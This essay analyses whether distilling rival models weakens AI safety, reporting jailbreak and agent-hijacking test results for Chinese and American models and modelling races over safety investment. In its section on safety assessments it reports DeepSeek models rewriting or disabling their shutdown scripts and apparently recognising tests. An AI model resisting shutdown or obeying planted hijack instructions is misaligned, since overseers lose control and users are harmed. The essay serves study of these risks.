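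Cisco ran the same test on five American models, which are listed in SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. OpenAI's o1 did best, failing on 26% of the prompts. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Futurism gives 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1, or 48 of the 50 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 96% would fail on all 50, as R1 did, about 13% of the time ($0.96^{50} \approx 0.13$), so the test can't reliably distinguish R1 from Llama. Meta is not one of the companies accused of copying a rival, yet its model was about as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's.

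Cisco tested DeepSeek's R1 and suggested that the company's cheap training methods, including distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". But the distillation Cisco describes is DeepSeek's use of R1 to train smaller models, which could not have made R1 itself less safe. Cisco's post offers no evidence on whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published a larger comparison in September 2025. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models and four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528 (an update of R1), complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

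CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often as those running on the American frontier models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs CAISI, as saying the results show that American AI dominates. The department therefore had an interest in the outcome. But the jailbreak gap is too large to be explained by small choices in the test design, and private testers have since found similar weaknesses.

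### Refusals that break under attack

By 2026 the Chinese models refused most direct harmful requests. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the American research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but gave harmful help 98% to 100% of the time under attack. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro behaved much the same way in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% under attack.

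DeepSeek and Moonshot either trained their models to refuse or used data that contained refusals. A model with no safety training would answer many of the direct requests, so these figures don't fit the simplest version of the accusation, that a distilled model has the teacher's skills and no safety training. However, the models' refusals don't hold up when someone tries to get around them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 plainly malicious or unauthorised cyber requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws but had no openly malicious framing. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than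 the other Chinese models in the test, but many more than the American ones.

None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did well on the kind of attack on which DeepSeek's R1-0528 had done worst, although both companies have been accused of distilling American models.

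Kimi K3 did less well on cyber misuse. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with no active defenders. The same attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Two other CAISI reports on these companies do not measure how well the models resist misuse. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and political censorship in 2025, and CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost.

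### What the accused companies have done about safety

The most thorough public assessment of a DeepSeek model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for. It covers the August 2026 version of V4 Pro. Concordia, a safety consultancy in Beijing, designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance, and states that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The tests covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and compared the model with its April version, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

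The August version of V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April one. Its dangerous capabilities were also below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding protections around the model, called guardrails, raised its scores under attack by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails, it was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models.

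Concordia also tested whether the model would interfere with its own shutdown. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing that took no money from DeepSeek, found similar behavior in the smaller V4.1 Flash, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). After a warning that shutdown was imminent, that model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations, and V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several of them, including one involving blackmail.

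Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognise they were being tested. Some of the improvement since April may therefore be due to the models getting better at spotting tests, and the shutdown results may not predict what the models would do in ordinary use.

Outside testing is becoming more common among Chinese developers. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, reports that Tencent, which is not among the accused companies, had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release. DeepSeek's assessment appeared more than three months after the version it covers, too late to affect the release, and nobody can recall downloaded weights.

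Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek had left a publicly known weakness of its previous model unfixed in V4 Pro. The evidence on other developers has gaps. CAISI notes that Z.AI published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. Outside tests concentrate on DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, and hardly cover Alibaba, to which Anthropic attributes by far the most copying.

### Why the tests do not identify the cause

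If a Chinese model fails a jailbreak test that an American model passes, distillation could be the cause, but so could several other differences between the two models.

**Investment in safety.** A developer can get strong refusals by paying people to write attacks and then training the model to resist them. A company that skips this work will release a model with weak refusals, whether or not it copied another model. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president, offered this explanation for R1, saying that it may have been cheaper to build because the money had perhaps not gone into safety and security (quoted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*).

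Each company trains its base model on its own selection of text, so the models differ in knowledge and behavior before any safety training begins.

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with the filters that ordinary customers get, but it ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights without adding any. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the 2025 tests of DeepSeek also used downloaded weights instead of the company's service. This is a fair way to find out what a criminal could do with each model. But it compares a model without filters to one with them, so it can't isolate the effect of training on either.

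Filters can greatly reduce unsafe answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, its risk control system cut R1's rate of unsafe answers to jailbroken questions by about 82 percentage points. CAISI measured a gap of 86 percentage points between R1-0528 and the American models. The two tests used different questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they show that missing filters could in principle produce a gap of that size.

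They probably don't account for all of it. One of the four American models was gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. If the 8% is a simple average over all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Struppek and colleagues also attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API and still succeeded almost every time. DeepSeek's refusals therefore seem weaker in themselves, though these results don't explain why.

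Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so CAISI treats its own test results as a lower limit on how easily people can misuse such a model. This is true whether or not the model was distilled from a rival's.

The timing of the alleged copying doesn't settle the matter either. Anthropic counted far more copying by DeepSeek in July 2026 than in its February report. If copying weakened safeguards, one might expect the August version of V4 Pro to be less safe than the April version, but Concordia found it safer. However, nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether any of the July data went into the August version, and the company probably did separate safety work between the two versions.

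Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so most of the traffic that Anthropic counted in June and July probably came too late to affect the model that CAISI tested.

### The comparison that would isolate distillation

To measure the effect of distillation, a researcher would start with two copies of one base model. The first would train on a rival model's answers to a set of prompts. The second would train on answers to the same prompts from another source, such as hired experts or its own checked answers, until it was about as capable as the first. The researcher would then give both models the same safety training and test them with the same attacks, without any filters.

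Let $H(d,s)$ be the share of harmful requests that a model answers after training on data $d$ and safety training $s$. The effect of copying is

$$\Delta = H(\text{copied}, s) - H(\text{own}, s)$$

$\Delta$ is worth measuring twice, once with no safety training and once with a good deal of it. If copying makes a difference only in models without safety training, the harm comes from developers skipping that training, and any developer willing to pay for it could fix the problem. If the difference persists after thorough safety training, something in the copied data makes a model harder to make safe. In the published comparisons between Chinese and American models, $d$, $s$ and the base model all differ, and often the filters do too.

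As with capability, nobody has published such an experiment on a frontier-scale model. Some smaller studies get part of the way.

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the same student models before and after distillation. To try to make models safer, they trained three open-weight students on the cautious replies OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, with GPT-4o judging the answers. On this test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time.

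| Student | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after | School maths before | School maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

All three student models became less safe after training on a safer model's replies. Llama's decline was not statistically significant, but Gemma's and Qwen's persisted when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Larger models from the same families also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

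Zhang and colleagues suggest three causes. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can overwrite what a model learned earlier, including its safety training. The student may also magnify the teacher's occasional failures. Finally, about a third of o1-mini's replies were borderline answers that discussed a sensitive subject carefully rather than simply refusing, which may have made it harder for the student to learn what it should and should not answer. When the researchers removed these answers from the data, the damage shrank or reversed.

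The experiment shows that a student can learn from thousands of cautious replies and still become easier to jailbreak. It does not show that using another company's model caused this, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a second set of students on similar replies from another source. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data written by people also weakened safety, so any fine-tuning of this kind might have had the same effect. Their training data also differ greatly from what the accused companies allegedly collected, which was mostly code, reasoning and agentic tasks.

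*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* found that distillation can weaken existing refusals. Its experiment is closer to those campaigns because it used ordinary instructions. It paired a larger and a smaller model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. All the models had already been through safety training, so a developer's failure to do that training cannot explain the loss. But the teacher and student in each pair came from the same developer, so the experiment tests distillation in general rather than copying from a rival.

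### The alternatives to copying also affect safety

A rival that stopped copying would have to train its model to reason some other way, which can also change the model's behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares ordinary instruction-following models with models that learned to reason by distillation, direct fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Distillation had mixed effects on safety. The share of toxic answers to harmless prompts rose from 17.7% to 20.3%, a smaller change than the other two methods produced. The share of answers containing stereotypes more than doubled, from 4.9% to 10.5%. But distillation gave the best privacy results of the three methods. In one kind of attack, the ordinary models leaked private information 96.5% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the distilled models.

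So even if a distilled model is less safe than it was before distillation, it may be no less safe than the model its developer would otherwise have built. The comparison with that alternative model matters more for judging whether stopping distillation would make Chinese models safer. The experiments used open models with cooperative teachers, so the exact percentages may not hold for a company that trains on Claude's answers.

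### What safety a student can learn

A distiller can copy a teacher's reasoning about safety, as well as its refusals and tone, which pass to a student when the data contain them. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on the reasoning traces of models that think through a request before deciding whether to answer it. A student's safety depended on its teacher, but larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students. A gap between teacher and student also remained.

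The choice of teacher also affected the students' general ability. A student with 14 billion parameters lost about half of its general usefulness after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion. A rival might therefore reasonably plan to copy safety from a strong American model, but it would have to deliberately ask that model for its reasoning about safety and test the result.

### Traits hidden in the data

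There may also be a way for a teacher's character to reach a student through data that have nothing to do with it. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. Their experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
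3. They fine-tune a student on the numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Later work partly explains this. A cat-loving teacher and one with another preference would write the same digit at most positions in a list. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a study in which hiding from the student the few positions where the teachers would differ mostly removed the effect. Another study it cites found that the instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed vector to the numbers inside the teacher. A student that learns to imitate the affected digits develops a similar vector, which also changes what it says about animals.

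If caution can pass between models through unrelated text, as a love of cats can, a rival's model might pick up some of Claude's caution from its answers about sorting algorithms. It might equally pick up unnoticed flaws. There are good reasons to doubt that either happens much between rival companies.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model. That makes sense if the teacher passes on the trait as a pattern of internal numbers, because a pattern that represents cats in one model may represent nothing in another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this with two open models, OLMo and Qwen, by training each on numbers the other had generated.

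| Trait | Qwen before | Qwen after OLMo's numbers | OLMo before | OLMo after Qwen's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Dog | 10.1% | 5.2% | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 6.2% |

In four of the six cases, the student named the teacher's favourite animal less often after training. In the other two, the increase was small, and the paper concludes that the traits did not transfer.

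Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, so a rival can't start from the same base model. DeepSeek and Moonshot train their own. Teacher and student are more likely to share a base model inside one company, where new models often share a base with older ones, or among developers who build on the same open-weight family. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studied how several traits pass together from teacher to student, used only pairs that started from the same model and left closed frontier models to future work.

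The condition may be less strict than it first seemed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that subliminal learning did not require the two models to share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. Its experiments used base models that had not been trained to chat, and the paper notes that evidence for transfer between different models remains limited. It also mentions work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text. Transfer through text is more relevant to the disputed cases than transfer through strings of numbers, because distillers collect text.

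Another reason for doubt is the way companies train large models. Most experiments on subliminal learning used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and the rank $r$ determines how much detail the correction can hold. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, training a rank-8 correction involves learning about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million for the full matrix.

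Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on this setting. A Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 50.4% at rank 32, but in only 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers updated all of the model's weights, the effect disappeared.

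The effect also depended on the standing instruction that tells the model who made it. When the researchers removed this instruction for the test, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. A company that trains a frontier model on billions of copied tokens has good reason to update all the weights, and its customers will use the model with many different instructions. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to pass Claude's caution, or its flaws, to Kimi or DeepSeek's models.

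### What the teacher's filters keep out

The teacher's filters don't carry over to the student, but they may still affect what it learns. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 lagged far behind in hacking but scored well elsewhere. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few working exploits.

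If so, a copied model could have weaker refusals than its teacher and also be less capable of the most dangerous tasks. The institutes had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, and a distiller using the public API would rarely see the answers those filters block. Filters are not a complete barrier, however. Mansurov and colleagues found that some graduate-level science reached student models through a teacher's answers to unrelated, harmless prompts.

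K3's weakness in hacking may not need a special explanation, though. The Decoder notes that Britain's institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, and that the new results fit this pattern. K3 is about four months behind Fable overall, so it may lag only slightly more in hacking than in general. Moonshot may also have put less work into exploits than into coding tools it can sell. Z.AI's abandoned attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, as Anthropic describes it, is better evidence that filters limit what a copier can take.

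## Whether copying weakens the incentive to invest in safety

If someone Claude refuses to help can get the same help from a copy of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards protect the public less than tests of Claude alone would suggest. The accusers also argue that copying makes it harder for careful developers to be cautious. They are concerned about unilateral safety investment, meaning the money and time that one developer spends on safety, or the revenue it gives up, without a matching commitment from its rivals.

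The argument combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that safeguards prevent less harm once copies exist. The second is that copying takes away revenue that would have paid for safety work. The third is that a developer with a shorter lead has less time for caution before a rival overtakes it.

### How much protection survives a copy

A small model, with invented numbers, shows how much protection a copy can remove. Suppose a developer's safeguards stop a share $e$ of the harm that its model would otherwise cause. Copies then appear and attract a share $q$ of all risky use. The copies keep a share $r$ of the original's protection, so they stop $re$ of the harm. Across both kinds of model, the share of harm averted is

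$$(1-q)\,e + q\,r\,e = e\,(1-q+qr)$$

| Case | $e$ | $q$ | $r$ | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 0.9 | 0 | – | 0.9 |
| Copies attract 40% of risky use | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Accidents, if copies have 10% of ordinary users | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Deliberate misuse, if every misuser switches | 0.9 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

The last two rows differ because of how people choose a model. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot, or whose coding agent deletes the wrong files, did not pick the model for its weak safeguards. For accidents like these, $q$ is roughly the copies' share of the market. Someone planning a cyberattack has a reason to try several models and use the one that helps. Copying therefore removes a much larger share of the protection against deliberate misuse than against accidents.

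The formula also shows how much harm further safety work would avert. Without copies, raising $e$ from 0.9 to 0.95 would avert another 5% of the harm. The same improvement would avert 3.5% if copies served 40% of risky use, and only 1.25% if every misuser had switched to a copy. A developer that judges safety work by the harm it prevents would have less reason to keep improving its filters against people who can switch to a copy.

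These figures probably overstate the loss because they come from a model that treats a copy as equal in capability to the original. A copy may be worse at the dangerous tasks, as Kimi K3 was at building exploits. Someone seeking to misuse AI would then have to choose between a stronger model that refuses and a weaker one that complies.

The model also compares a world with copies to one where every misuser faces the original's safeguards. In practice, some would use another weakly protected open-weight model even without distillation. If 30% of risky use would have gone to such models anyway, and they were as weakly protected as the copies, the share of harm averted without distillation would be about 0.70. Distillation would then lower it to 0.63, a loss of 0.07 instead of 0.27. The amount of protection that copying removes therefore depends on how good the alternatives would have been,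 and the same uncertainty surrounds the capability gap.

### The months before the copy

Safeguards protect at full strength until a copy arrives. Suppose a model's dangerous abilities matter for a year after release, because by then defenders have adapted or everyone has something better. If a copy appears after four months and every deliberate misuser switches to it at once, the average protection over the year is

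$$\frac{4\times 0.9 + 8\times 0.225}{12} = 0.45$$

That is half of what the safeguards would achieve without a copy, but twice what the last row of the table suggests. If the copy takes eight months, the average rises to 0.675. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 are also about four months apart on Epoch AI's scale, though someone distilling only one skill might be quicker.

Some of the benefit lasts after the delay ends. A company that uses the four months to fix a software flaw is still protected from attacks that exploit it when the copy arrives. The delay helps less against a biological attack, because vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer to prepare.

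The delay between a model's release and the appearance of a copy gives developers a reason to keep investing in safeguards even when they expect to be copied. It also makes staged release more valuable, since a distiller can't collect answers from a model it can't access. A developer that offers its strongest model only to a small group of vetted customers for three months before general release adds up to three months to the period in which its safeguards work fully.

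### Whether rivals copy the safety work too

In the model, a developer can also avert harm by raising $r$, the share of protection that copies keep. Raising $r$ from 0.25 to 0.5 would increase the share of harm averted from 0.63 to 0.72, while perfecting the developer's own safeguards would increase it only to 0.70. Once copies are common, a developer can prevent more harm by helping rivals protect their models than by further improving its own safeguards.

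Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long described the company's strategy in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic publishes its technical safety methods so that other companies can adopt them, and its responsible practices attract good staff, which pushes competitors to adopt similar ones. On this view, a rival that learns from Anthropic's work could end up safer as well as more capable.

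Concordia AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro with added guardrails suggest that the safety methods work on the accused companies' models. But a rival has to choose to use these methods, whereas it already has a commercial reason to copy coding and reasoning. Copying the safe model's answers doesn't replace adopting its methods either, since Zhang and colleagues found that student models trained on a safer model's cautious replies became less safe.

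Published methods also work better against accidents, and in services that a rival runs itself, than against people who download an open-weight copy to misuse it and leave the guardrails off. For that kind of misuse, $r$ stays low unless someone finds protections that survive further training.

### Who pays for safety

Copying could reduce safety spending by reducing the developer's revenue, since a copier with lower costs can charge less. If a developer spent a fixed share of its revenue on safety, losing a tenth of that revenue to copies would cut its safety budget by a tenth.

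The share of a developer's spending that goes to safety can change. A company under pressure might cut safety work first, because customers notice a missing feature sooner than a missing safety test. Or it might slow its capability research, which costs more than safety work.

The public record doesn't show that copying has left Anthropic short of money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic had two consecutive profitable quarters and was presenting investors with a $30 trillion potential market. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in recent months the company has moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. This happened in the same year as the largest copying campaigns Anthropic has reported. Anthropic might have spent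 even more on safety without those campaigns, but outsiders can't tell.

The revenue argument also assumes that safety is purely a cost. Amodei disputes this, citing recruitment. Amodei asks candidates who accept an offer from Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice led them to choose it. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

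Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but sees a weakness in the evidence. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has reason to praise its safety practices, so other companies may overestimate how much such practices matter for hiring. The story also comes from the chief executive of the company that benefits from it.

Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November 2026, after Amodei announced a delay in training the next model. This is evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution. But it was one morning's trading in a company that had listed only that month, the announcement covered much else, and investors may have expected the delay to cost little.

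Customers are likely to reward some kinds of safety more than others. A bank that uses an AI agent wants it to resist hijacking and keep data private, and will pay for that. When the model refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, it mostly protects people who are not the developer's customers, and the bank gains almost nothing directly. The bank also loses a little whenever a filter blocks a legitimate request by mistake.

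Cheap copies could strengthen developers' bias toward safety that customers pay for over safety that protects everyone else. If many companies sell similar abilities at low prices, a developer has to compete on something else, and reliability and trust are obvious candidates. Copying a model's answers does not reproduce its developer's legal guarantees or account checks. Competition from copies might therefore increase spending on the first kind of safety while reducing the return on the second.

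Karpf doubts that companies competing for customers and investors will restrain themselves, and argues that regulation has to change which uses of a technology are profitable. Regulators could in principle reward precautions whose benefits go to the public. But if such rules bind only the original developer and not the copier, they add to the developer's costs and do nothing about copies that lack safeguards.

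### Racing with less of a lead

The best-known model of how a shrinking lead affects caution comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

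A team receives 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team receives $1-m$, where $m$ is what the paper calls enmity. A team with $m=1$ considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and a team with $m=0$ doesn't mind who wins safely.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $L$. The runner-up can win by cutting its own safety level to just below $s-L$, which gives it an expected payoff of about $s-L$. If it lets the leader win, it can expect $s(1-m)$. It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

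$$s(1-m) \ge s-L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s \le \frac{L}{m}$$

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most the smaller of $L/m$ and 1. With $m=0.5$ and a lead of 0.4, the safety level is 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If copying halves the lead, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%.

Copying can also bring more teams into the race by lowering the cost of entry. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's "Racing to the Precipice", chance determines each team's capability, with all values from 0 to some maximum $\mu$ equally likely. The average gap between the best two of $n$ teams is then $\mu/(n+1)$, so going from two teams to five halves it. The paper found that extra teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Copying makes skill matter less relative to risk-taking, because a team that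 can copy skill needs less of its own.

They also concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Benchmarks and paid APIs already make much of that information public, and a company that has sent millions of prompts to a rival's model knows that model's capabilities very well.

The model has one race with one finish line, while developers release new AI models every few months. It also treats each team's capability as fixed from the start, but part of a copier's capability comes from the leader's releases. This weakens the conclusion in one respect, because the copier has no new models to learn from if the leader stops releasing them. If a rival gets half its progress from copying, and all the companies it copies pause releases for six weeks, it would close the gap by about three weeks of progress instead of six, although it could still extract skills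 from the models already on sale.

A developer whose rival relies heavily on copying therefore loses less ground by withholding a model and more by releasing one. In a simple race, by contrast, competitors gain the full length of any delay. The advantage of withholding disappears if another company releases a model of similar strength, because the rival can then copy that one.

### Which rival sets the pace

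In the race model, the leader's caution depends on its nearest rival, and Anthropic's nearest rivals are American. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China and about an eighth of a twelve-month one.

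Chinese copying may have little effect on how much a single American company is willing to invest in safety, because OpenAI or Google would overtake Anthropic before Moonshot did. Copying among American companies, which Musk partly admitted xAI had done, could affect this more directly.

Distillation would matter far more than it does now if the American companies agreed to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Each company is now watching its American competitors, but if they coordinated, they would have less to fear from one another, and their lead over China would determine how long they could wait.

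The September essay suggested that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and argued that coordination would give developers this time without sacrificing the American lead. With a lead of six to twelve months, that works only if Chinese developers also slow down, whether by agreement, because they lose access to chips, or because they have less to copy. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so Lifland concludes that reducing the risk this far probably requires an international agreement.

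### Caution as a shared problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described the same pressure as a collective-action problem. They argued that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in safety than all of them would prefer. Each company might want everyone to be careful, yet be afraid to go first. Whether they can cooperate depends on how much they trust one another, how much they all gain from cooperating, how little a careful company loses if another cheats, how little the cheater gains, and how bad it is for everyone if nobody cooperates.

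A two-company version makes the effect of copying easier to see. Let $x$ be what caution costs a company when its rival is careless, and $g$ what caution gains it when its rival is careful too. If $p$ is the probability that the rival will be careful, caution pays when $pg > (1-p)x$, or

$$p > \frac{x}{x+g}$$

If $x$ and $g$ are equal, a company should be careful whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. Copying can raise $x$, because a careless rival gets the careful company's research cheaply and reaches the market sooner. It can also lower $g$, because even if both companies restrain their own models, a third may offer a copy without safeguards, so their joint caution protects less. If $x$ rises from 2 to 3 and $g$ falls from 2 to 1, the company needs to be 75% confident that its rival will be careful, instead of 50%.

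Fake accounts and hidden payments also damage trust, which any agreement on safety needs. But copying does not change the last of the five conditions, that a disaster that harms everyone would harm the copier too. The two sides therefore still have something to negotiate about.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield treated trust, oversight and incentives as things that companies and governments can change, so they did not think companies were bound to underinvest in safety. In the race model, by contrast, the teams' enmity and the rewards of winning are fixed. If companies have some way to verify what the others are doing, a shorter lead caused by distillation need not make them less cautious.

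*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The statement does not mention distillation, and the pressure it describes would exist even if every company did all of its own research.

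### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's conduct that year gives some evidence in both directions. In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause if safeguards fell behind, which it had made in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sets out which safeguards Anthropic requires as its models become more dangerous. In the revised version, Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others with weaker protections went ahead.

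This is close to the collective-action account and applies to any rival that keeps going, whether or not it copies. Anthropic published its first report on distillation in the same month, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected. According to The Next Web, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cited the decision in November when it organised a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

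Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend and value. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

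In a separate decision about models it had already trained, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" it wanted for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes this passage, but its opening paragraphs treat the two decisions as one. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

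Amodei does not cite distillation as a reason for either the training delay or the pause on general release. Better security for the weights guards against theft, not distillation, and the misuse classifiers are meant to stop dangerous use of Anthropic's own models. Pausing general release keeps the new models' answers away from distillers, but that effect is not evidence of the decision's purpose.

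A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic could slow down because it and OpenAI had made distillation much harder, which had caused Chinese companies to start falling behind. The guess is coherent and fits the race model, but the commenter cites nothing from Anthropic to support it.

Anthropic again cited distillation in July when it argued for tighter export controls on China, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). So the company has publicly treated copying as a reason for the government to act, but has not named it as a reason to test its own models more or less.

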